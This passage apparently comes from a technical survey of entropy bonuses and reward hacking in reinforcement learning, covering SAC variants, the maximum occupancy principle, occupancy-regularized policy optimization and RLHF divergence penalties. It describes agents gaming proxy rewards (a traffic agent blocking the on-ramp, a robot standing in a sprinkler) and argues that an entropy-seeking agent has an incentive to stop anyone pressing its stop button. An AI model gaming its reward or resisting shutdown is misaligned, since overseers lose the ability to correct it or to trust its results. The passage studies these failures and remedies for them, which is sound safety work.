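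Yu and colleagues call this effect *reward inflation*, and they also found it outside their five-node example, in a simulated two-legged walker. The robot could earn 300 by reaching the far end of a course and lost 100 if it fell. Soon after a million training steps, SAC had learned to do the splits and stay on the ground. This didn't count as a fall, so the episode ran to its limit of 1,600 steps and the entropy bonus accumulated. The bonus began to shrink at about 1.2 million steps because the software was lowering the temperature, but the robot still hadn't fully unlearned the splits at two million. With continuous actions, the entropy can also be negative, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode too early.

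The experiments tested two remedies. *SACLite*, the variant that learned the five-node task, uses entropy only in the policy update. *SACZero* subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus so that a typical step gets no extra reward. Both learned to walk faster than SAC. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACLite also beat SACZero, which suggests that future entropy can distract an agent even when it no longer rewards long episodes. SAC also did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks that have no end state. On four standard locomotion tasks the three methods performed about equally well, so the problem does not affect every task.

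Yu and colleagues also trained the three methods on six navigation tasks that allowed only one safety violation per 2,000 steps. SACLite and SACZero met this limit by the end of training. SAC had trouble doing so on the two pushing tasks, where it also struggled to reach the goals. The training software was already adjusting the weight of the safety constraint, and a changing entropy bonus made the values harder to learn.

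In *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (2025), Choe and Kim found the same wandering when they added future entropy to PPO's reward. In an empty grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps, a small change in temperature turned a nearly perfect agent into one that took about 150 steps on average. Their remedy, *Entropy Advantage Policy Optimisation* (EAPO), estimates future reward and future entropy separately and gives entropy its own discount factor. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal.

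| Method | Temperature 0.002 | Temperature 0.003 | Temperature 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy added to the reward | 10.03 | 147.58 | 205.59 |
| EAPO, entropy discount 0.99 | 10.15 | 10.85 | 252.20 |
| EAPO, entropy discount 0.9 | 10.07 | 10.65 | 11.84 |

On their own, separate estimates only raised the temperature at which the agent began to wander. The lower discount prevented wandering throughout this range because, by the calculation above, acting at random forever is worth 1.39 with an entropy discount of 0.9, instead of 13.9.

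EAPO also did well on the 16 ProcGen games, where Choe and Kim trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. With an entropy discount of 0.8, its average normalized score on the new levels was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for PPO with its usual bonus. Agents trained at the higher temperature did no better in training than those at the lower one, and often did worse, but they did better on the new levels. This gives some support to the hope of robustness, though the experiment measured scores, not safety. A version of SAC for discrete actions scored 0.11 and did reasonably well only in games where surviving longer also earns more points.

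These remedies have a drawback that neither group measured. In Massiani and colleagues' experiments, an agent avoids dead ends because it counts entropy many steps ahead. At an entropy discount of 0.8, entropy ten steps ahead counts for about a tenth of its full value, so the agent would still stay away from an edge but would have little reason to avoid a distant trap. Under SACLite, it would not have even that reason, because future entropy does not count at all.

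One test by Yu and colleagues suggests that the loss may be small. They trained SAC and SACLite to cross a square area, then put an L-shaped obstacle in the way. SAC earned 9.46 on average and SACLite 9.68, compared with a best possible return of about 10.3 without the obstacle. They did not report results for an agent trained without any entropy term, so we can't tell how much of this robustness came from entropy. Ordinary randomness in training may account for some of it. Massiani and colleagues cite a textbook result on the cliff grid: an agent that learns the value of its own partly random behaviour chooses a safer path because it sometimes falls off the edge. SACLite learns from random behaviour in the same way.

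### Survival without a reward

If future entropy gives an agent a reason to keep going, it should do so even when there is no task. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents with no reward at all. Their *maximum occupancy principle* tells an agent to maximize

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t) ) ],

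where the first term is action entropy and the second is the entropy of the next state. In most of their experiments β was zero, which leaves the entropy bonus on its own. An absorbing state, in which the agent can only stay put, is worth exactly zero. Any state with choices ahead is worth more, so the agent avoids dying although nothing penalizes death.

In one experiment, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with a food source in one corner. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. The entropy-seeking agent stored up energy and visited all four rooms. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random died before exploring much. When its energy was low, the entropy-seeking agent headed for food with little or no randomness. It gave up entropy for a few steps because starving would have left it with no later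 choices.

The behaviour became more elaborate in richer environments. A simulated mouse learned to lure a cat around an obstacle so that it could reach the food behind it. The mouse ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a comparison mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also used SAC to train a four-legged robot with every reward set to zero. An episode ended if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay on its feet and walk about, sometimes jumping or spinning.

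This drive to survive is useful in a walking robot. But a stop button that leaves an agent with nothing to do is also an absorbing state, so the agent has the same incentive to keep anyone from pressing it. That incentive can be large compared with the value of the task, as the value of 13.9 for wandering showed. Replacing entropy with a penalty for divergence from the uniform policy removes the incentive, as it did in the five-node example. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observe that this version no longer favours states with many available actions, which was a defect for their purposes.

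Rewarding an agent for entropy does not necessarily make it seek information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with α = β = 1 in which one action reveals which of two worlds the agent is in, while another leads at random to one of two uninformative states. The agent makes no further choices after either action. The random transition earns a bonus of ln 2, so the optimal policy picks the uninformative action two-thirds of the time. Agents with similar action entropy can also behave very differently. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) matched an occupancy-seeking agent with one that minimizes risk and ambiguity, so that they had similar policy entropy and survived about equally long. The occupancy-seeking agent travelled between two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the other agent 3.8 times.

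### Tasks with little room for error

In the experiments on survival, an agent that failed lost its choice of actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) instead studies tasks where success requires precision and an agent that fails can still act freely, but to no effect. For example, a drone that has strayed far from its path can still spin its rotors in many ways, but they are all about equally useless.

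The smallest example has a temperature of 1 and actions between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and any other to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. An ordinary agent goes to the good state and earns 1.

The maximum-entropy agent, if it reaches the good state, also stays within the narrow range almost always. But a uniform choice over a range of width 0.2 has an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats, so the state's soft value is 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state the agent can use the whole range, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which gives a higher soft value of −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The exact optimum therefore goes to the bad state 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its bell-shaped policy had to settle on one side and chose the wrong one. PPO learned to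 choose the good state. The good state has the higher soft value only at temperatures below about 0.87.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add such a trap to any task with continuous actions. Their construction, the *entropic bifurcation extension*, inserts a new state before each state that the agent could reach from a chosen point. In the new state, one range of actions leads to the original state and another ends the episode. Adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward for ending the episode can give the new state any soft value.

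In an example with α = 1 and no discounting, an agent with a softmax policy chooses between two destinations worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one 73% of the time. Suppose each destination is then placed behind a gate, where the agent takes an action between 0 and 1. The gate to the better destination opens for only a tenth of that range, and any other action ends the episode at a heavy loss. The gate to the worse destination opens for every action. The soft value of the better route falls to 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30, while that of the worse route stays at 0, so the agent picks the better route only 21% of the time. An agent without the entropy bonus is unaffected, since it can always choose an action that opens the gate.

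Repeating the construction at every state yields a task in which the maximum-entropy optimum is as bad as the worst policy of the original task, while the ordinary optimum is as good as before. This holds after training has converged, so better exploration or more data would not help. The theorem does not show how often real tasks contain such traps, so Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, on six simulated control tasks.

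SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks that need precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a curved path, flying a quadrotor along a line, and walking with a four-legged robot. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor in a simplified simulation where it controlled only thrust and pitch. When it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO succeeded. Tuning the temperature automatically improved SAC on some of the three tasks but never brought it up to PPO's level.

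To test whether entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of values on the same data without the entropy bonus. They compared the two sets at critical moments, such as when the vehicle was about to leave its path. The values trained with the bonus were highest for an action that took the vehicle further off course, while those trained without it were highest for a small range of actions that combined braking and steering back, which is what PPO did.

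SAC did better on the other three tasks. In one, the agent has to get around a wall to reach its goal, and PPO got stuck at the wall because moving straight ahead brought a small immediate reward. In Hopper, SAC tried a risky forward lean that had a low plain value at that stage of training but led to higher rewards later. The distortion that ruined SAC's control of the quadrotor helped on these tasks because the agent could recover from a poor choice and learn from it.

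Zhang and colleagues then modified SAC to use the bonus selectively. Their variant, *SAC-AdaEnt*, samples several actions in each state and compares their values with and without future entropy. If the values differ too much, it updates the policy using those without entropy. Since it keeps entropy in the policy update, it behaves like SACLite in those states and like SAC in all others. The table gives average returns with standard deviations, where higher is better.

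| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed temperature | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is convincing, since the average loss fell by almost half and the runs became much more consistent. On the vehicle task, the spread between runs is about as large as the improvement. On Hopper, the agent kept most of its performance but became less consistent. The same change also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy method, on the vehicle and the quadrotor. It came close to fixed-temperature SAC on the vehicle but remained far behind on the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because reliably comparing the two sets of values is unrealistic with many action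 dimensions.

### From simulated robots to general systems

The failures in these experiments follow from the objective, so they should carry over to any system that trains on reward plus discounted future entropy. A more capable optimizer would pursue the entropy bonus more reliably and in more ways, such as by gaining access to more actions. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, permission to use ten times as many commands raises the largest possible bonus by 0.1 × ln 10 / 0.01, or 23, which is again more than the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. This does not apply to a method such as standard PPO, which rewards randomness only in the states the agent already visits.

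The benefit that Massiani and colleagues found is less likely to carry over to language models, because it depends on dangerous states having noticeably fewer safe actions. Next to the cliff, one move in four is fatal, and avoiding it lowers the maximum entropy by 0.29 nats. A language model might have 100,000 tokens to choose from. If ten of them would be harmful at some point in an answer, avoiding them lowers the maximum by only 0.0001 nats, far too little to steer the model away from such points. Someone also has to define failure before a penalty can discourage it. A simulator can detect a fall from the angle of a robot's body, but there is no comparable measurement for detecting a subtle flaw in a program.

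The robots also faced a simple disturbance, random noise that was independent of what the agent was trying to do. Falls were counted regardless of the agent's score up to that point. A controller that stays upright when its motors misfire can pursue its objective under difficult conditions, which is useful if the objective is right but gives no protection if it is wrong.

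## Experiments on reward hacking: limits on actions and limits on states visited

When the reward itself is wrong, the usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from a reference policy that people already trust. Developers use it in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where a *reward model*, trained on people's judgments of sample answers, scores the answers of a language model. Training maximizes

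E[U] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref),

where U is the reward model's score, π_ref is the language model before this stage, and β is the price of one nat of divergence. The entropy bonus, as explained earlier, is the same penalty with a uniform π_ref.

A reference policy that rarely does harm gives some protection, but a high enough score overcomes it, as the comparison with quantilizers showed. If the reference policy exploits a bug in the grader once in a million answers, the exploit becomes as likely as a sound answer when it scores about 13.8β higher. With an entropy bonus and two available actions, the exploit becomes as likely as soon as the scores are equal.

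A second reason to stay close to the reference policy is that the reward model learns from answers similar to that policy's, so its scores are most reliable on such answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which true performance began to fall once the divergence from the reference policy grew too large.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this idea. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the *proxy*, the reward that the designers actually wrote or learned. Draw states and actions as often as the reference policy visits them. The proxy is *r-correlated* if, over those draws,

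E[ (R̃ − J̃_ref)/σ̃ · (R − J_ref)/σ ] = r, with r > 0,

where J̃_ref and J_ref are the averages of the two rewards under the reference policy and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The definition excludes two cases that few people would call hacking: optimizing an objective unrelated to the designers' aim, which is not a proxy, and learning a policy that improves less than it could have. A proxy can still have very large errors in states that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not cover them. Learned rewards usually qualify as proxies. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

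### A guarantee based on states visited

The main theorem uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ d_π(s,a)² / d_ref(s,a) − 1.

Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the policy visits nothing that the reference policy never visits, then

G ≥ (1/r) [ g − √(1 − r²) √χ² ].

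If both rewards are standardized, the proxy can be written as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can change the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, a proxy gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75. At the same divergence, a proxy gain of 1.0 gives a lower bound of −0.25, so the true reward may not improve. The same inequality limits the proxy gain g to √χ², so the bound is positive only when g exceeds a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 60% for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3.

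The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the reference policy, so exact optimization always selects a policy that the bound guarantees is at least as good. But it may not find a better one. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but no policy has a positive bound. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so if that policy does harm, a slightly better one may still do harm.

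### How a small change in actions can lead elsewhere

RLHF penalizes divergence between action distributions, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Suppose the cleaning robot works in a hall with an open door to a stairwell. At each step it either keeps cleaning or goes down the stairs, and it can't climb back up. The reference policy goes down by accident with a probability of 0.1% per step. With γ = 0.99, it spends 9.0% of its discounted time in the stairwell. If the probability rises to 1%, the share rises to 49.7%.

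| Comparison of the two policies | Divergence |
|---|---|
| KL, actions | 0.007 nats |
| KL, places visited | 0.55 nats |
| χ², places visited | 2.02 |

Suppose a faulty sensor makes the proxy reward 1 per step in the stairwell and 0 in the hall, while the true reward is 0 in the stairwell and 1 in the hall. The policy change raises the average proxy reward by 0.41 and incurs a penalty of 0.007β, so it increases the penalized objective unless β exceeds about 58. Such a proxy can still correlate positively with the true reward overall if it is accurate in enough other parts of the building.

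A plain entropy bonus makes the problem worse. Action entropy in the hall is highest when the robot goes down the stairs half the time, and a robot that does so spends 98% of its time in the stairwell.

A designer who knew about the stairs could set β above 58, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no setting works in every environment. Their result covers every *f-divergence*, a family that includes KL and χ², and every increasing function of an f-divergence. For any fixed penalty of this kind, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy beats the reference policy on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward.

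In their construction, the reference policy leaves a good state for a bad one with probability 1 − γ per step, and the altered policy does so with twice that probability. In the good state, the altered policy diverges from the reference by 0.0039 nats per step at γ = 0.99 and by 0.00039 at γ = 0.999. In both cases, the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two-thirds, so with a longer horizon, the same harm requires less divergence per step.

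This gap disappears for a language model that only writes text. Only one sequence of tokens can lead to each partial answer, so the KL divergence over tokens equals the KL divergence over occupancy measures. If a whole answer counts as a single action, the equality holds for every f-divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two divergences to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

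They also argue for using χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy reaches a state once in a million steps and the new policy reaches it once in ten. That state contributes 0.1 × ln(100,000) = 1.15 nats to the KL divergence, but about 10,000 to the χ² divergence. The penalty uses the square root of χ², which is still about 100.

### Four realistic settings and a tomato garden

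Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on proxies that agents are known to exploit:

- *Traffic.* Some autonomous cars share a highway merge with simulated human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short average commute. An agent trained on the proxy alone stops a car on the on-ramp, so the highway flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever.
- *Pandemic response.* The agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
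- *Blood glucose.* The agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- *Human feedback.* A language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The experiments also included a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but an agent trained on the proxy alone got less true reward than the reference policy did.

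Action penalties are easy to add because both policies' action probabilities are available. Occupancy measures have no direct formula, so the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO), trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output estimates log(d_π/d_ref), which ORPO uses to lower the reward for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

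The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Human feedback | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
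| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ², states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Action penalties prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, the unpenalized agent scored −599.0, while the agent with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4. But that score is no better than the reference policy's, and in the pandemic task action penalties barely improved on the reference policy. Penalizing states and actions together recovered 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose task. In the traffic task, its advantage over action penalties was small, and the χ² penalty on states alone barely beat the reference policy.

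Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a designer would not have. This matters less when a wide range of weights works well. In the language-model runs, they tried nine weights for each divergence. With χ², five weights spanning a hundredfold range beat the reference policy. With KL, only two did, and at a third of the best weight the true reward fell to 12.73. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the answers trained with χ² to the reference policy's 52.8% of the time, and those trained with KL 51.5% of the time. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

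### The entropy bonus in these runs

The four simulated tasks also bear on whether an entropy bonus reduces reward hacking, though Laidlaw and colleagues did not set out to test this. All of these runs used PPO-style training with an entropy bonus, whose coefficient was 0.01 in the traffic, glucose and tomato grid tasks and fell from 0.1 to 0.01 during training in the pandemic task. Even with this bonus, the agents trained without a penalty for departing from the reference policy hacked the reward in all four tasks.

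This is weak evidence about entropy bonuses in general. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned the training settings, including the entropy coefficient, mainly so that hacking would occur without a penalty. They report no runs with the bonus removed or strengthened, so it is unclear whether the bonus made hacking slightly rarer. A direct test would train on the same proxies at a range of entropy coefficients, with everything else fixed, and compare the true rewards. The existing runs do show that an agent can go from −72.6 to −599.0 on the glucose task while training with a small entropy bonus of the kind engineers add for exploration.

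### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train against an imaginary opponent. The opponent picks the worst reward among all those that have correlation r with the proxy. Any such reward, once standardized, is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component uncorrelated with it, and the opponent may choose that component freely. The worst case is therefore

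G ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.8, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.75 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues call training on this bound *max-min* optimization. A linear variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, which gives the opponent fewer options.

They also found that ORPO trains its discriminator too little, so the discriminator fails to detect when a policy visits states that the reference policy never reached. They ran a version of ORPO that trains the discriminator more. The table shows the true rewards in their runs. All the figures come from a separate set of experiments, and the traffic figures are in single units.

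| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Human feedback | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |

In the pandemic task, ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition used by ORPO's inventors. Max-min avoided this, but it earned less true reward than ORPO in traffic, human feedback and the tomato grid. Max-min's advantage is in the worst case. On the glucose task, under the worst correlated reward, max-min scored 1.7 standard deviations below the reference policy and ORPO scored 27.5 below.

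The worst-case figures for max-min ranged from −0.10 in human feedback to −268 in traffic, and ORPO's were also negative in all five settings. At the correlations Liu and colleagues used, the bound therefore did not guarantee that either method would beat the reference policy in any setting, although most of the policies did beat it on the true reward. The linear variant reached positive worst-case values against linear rewards, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, but these fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the opponent could use the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training.

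Both methods need a well-chosen penalty strength. Liu and colleagues choose r by the worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. But in the traffic environment, among values of r from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a max-min policy that beat the reference policy. ORPO also seems sensitive to implementation details. In the tomato grid, Liu and colleagues obtained true rewards below 1 with penalty weights from 0.021 to 0.05, while Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 8 or more at 0.025 and 0.05.

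### Heavy-tailed errors

Even where actions and occupancies coincide, as in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty can fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

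Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Under the reference policy, an answer scores above a million once in 10^18 attempts. A new policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 15. Its divergence is roughly

10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³) ≈ 0.0003 nats.

If the reward followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

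Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem implies less harm than the name suggests. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average utility, so the optimization has achieved nothing, but it has not made things much worse. However, harm can also be heavy-tailed. If the reference policy very rarely does enormous damage, then by the same arithmetic a policy with almost no KL divergence from it can multiply the expected damage. A quantilizer's cap on each action would prevent this.

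A χ² penalty closes this gap when the reward has finite variance under the reference policy, because the average reward can then rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². In the example, χ² is about 100 million. Kwa and colleagues point to a bounded or light-tailed reward as a simpler remedy. A pass/fail grader gives a bounded reward, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favour of KL penalties. Suppose the proxy is the true utility plus an error, utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Then the utility of the best penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's content.

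To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which makes it a very poor exploit. This is reassuring for those two models, but light-tailed scores don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, and later sources of reward may behave differently.

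The theorem also does not predict that training will find the dangerous policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which might still allow utility to improve. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back.

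### An imitator that is unsure

All of these results take the reference policy as given, but in practice it is often a model trained to imitate people. The argument by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues about such imitators, which came up in connection with human continuations, is stronger for long plans than for single actions. A Bayesian imitator averages over hypotheses about what the trusted person would do. If it gives weight w to the hypothesis that the person would follow some plan, it gives every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the plan gives it. Following the plan therefore diverges from the imitator by at most

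ln(1/w) nats in total, however long the plan is.

With w = 0.001, the total is 6.9 nats, as in the earlier single-action example. Over a plan of 10,000 actions, that averages only 0.0007 nats per action.

The argument assumes that the imitator is close to Bayesian, that it is uncertain enough to assign some probability to a harmful plan, and that the agent is capable enough to find the plan and gain from it. More data lowers that probability in familiar situations, but an agent may be able to create situations the data never covered. Cohen and co-workers also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning. They took the result as evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, but judged 2024 systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

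Penalizing occupancies has the same problem. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues used reference policies trained to imitate, respectively, a model of human driving, a standard insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. Their theorem compares the new policy with the imitator. If the imitator sometimes enters states that the original would have avoided, the penalty allows the new policy to enter them too.

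## Training runs with language models

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on tasks where a program can check its answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. An answer typically earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Developers often leave out the penalty for departing from a reference policy. Token entropy usually falls to almost zero during training if nothing counteracts this, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Several teams have tried to prevent it with an entropy bonus, but found that the bonus does little at a low coefficient and ruins the model at a high one.

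### Why correct answers lower entropy

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, say eight. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

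Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, work out what this does to entropy. Let z(a) be the *logit* of token a, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. If a small update changes the logits by Δz(a), then

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),

with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the policy. In an idealized form of the update, Δz(a) is a step size η times the advantage of a. Entropy therefore falls when the likely tokens have high advantages, and it rises when the rare tokens do.

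Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only one of them leads to a correct answer. If the likely token is the correct one, the covariance between log-probability and reward is 0.20, so entropy falls by about 0.20η, whereas entropy rises by the same amount if the rare token is correct. A model with some mathematical ability gives the correct token the higher probability more often than not, so the falls outweigh the rises. In the runs Cui and colleagues measured, the covariance started high and stayed mostly positive.

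The fall in entropy also reinforces itself, according to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on a few GPUs. As entropy drops, the answers in a group become more alike and tend to earn the same reward. When they do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, all eight answers in a group get the same result less than 1% of the time. If it has a 95% chance, they do so 66% of the time.

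In one of Verma's runs, the entropy of a 4-billion-parameter search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 steps. The entropy of a 14-billion-parameter coding agent fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the agent's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

### The link between entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding, without an entropy bonus or a reference penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

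Within each run, the formula

R = −a exp(H) + b

fitted the accuracy R closely, with H the average token entropy and a and b two constants for the model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants on the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

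Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when its entropy is used up. The fit alone does not establish this, because both quantities change quickly and then level off, as they would if the model had simply learned to solve most of the problems within its reach. The formula also gives lower accuracy at higher entropy, so an intervention that raises entropy can improve accuracy only if the model stops following the formula. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from other policies found different patterns.

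### Why a uniform bonus often fails

An ordinary entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability across the whole vocabulary. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million at an average step. Nearly all the others would make no sense at that point in the text, but the bonus favours them for the same reason it favours an outcome with many duplicate actions.

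Small errors also compound over a long answer. If each token has a probability ε of leaving sensible text, an answer of T tokens stays sensible with probability

(1 − ε)^T.

If the chance of an error at each token, ε, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one error is 63% over 1,000 tokens and more than 99.9% over 8,192. To have a 90% chance of writing 8,192 tokens without an error, a model needs an ε of about 0.0013%.

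*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why entropy bonuses fail in language models but work in small games. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a bad token, which is too pessimistic. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that models check and correct their own work, and tend to do so where entropy is high.

The softmax formula gives a rough limit on the coefficient α. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer with probability p, and each of 150,000 others leads to certain failure. Keeping the combined probability of the others below about 0.1% requires

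p ≥ α ln(150,000 × 1,000) ≈ 18.8α.

The model would already have to solve 94% of problems at α = 0.05, but only 1.9% at α = 0.001. These figures are only a guide, because training software rescales the advantages and a model can recover from some bad tokens, but they fit the published runs fairly well.

| Study | Model | Coefficient | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0001 and 0.001 | On mathematics problems, higher accuracy with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, lower with 4,096 or more |
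| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.01 | On a number puzzle, accuracy 30.0 points lower with a limit of 32 tokens and 64.1 points lower with 512 |
| Hu and colleagues | Not specified | 0.05 | Entropy rose to its maximum, with the policy close to uniform |
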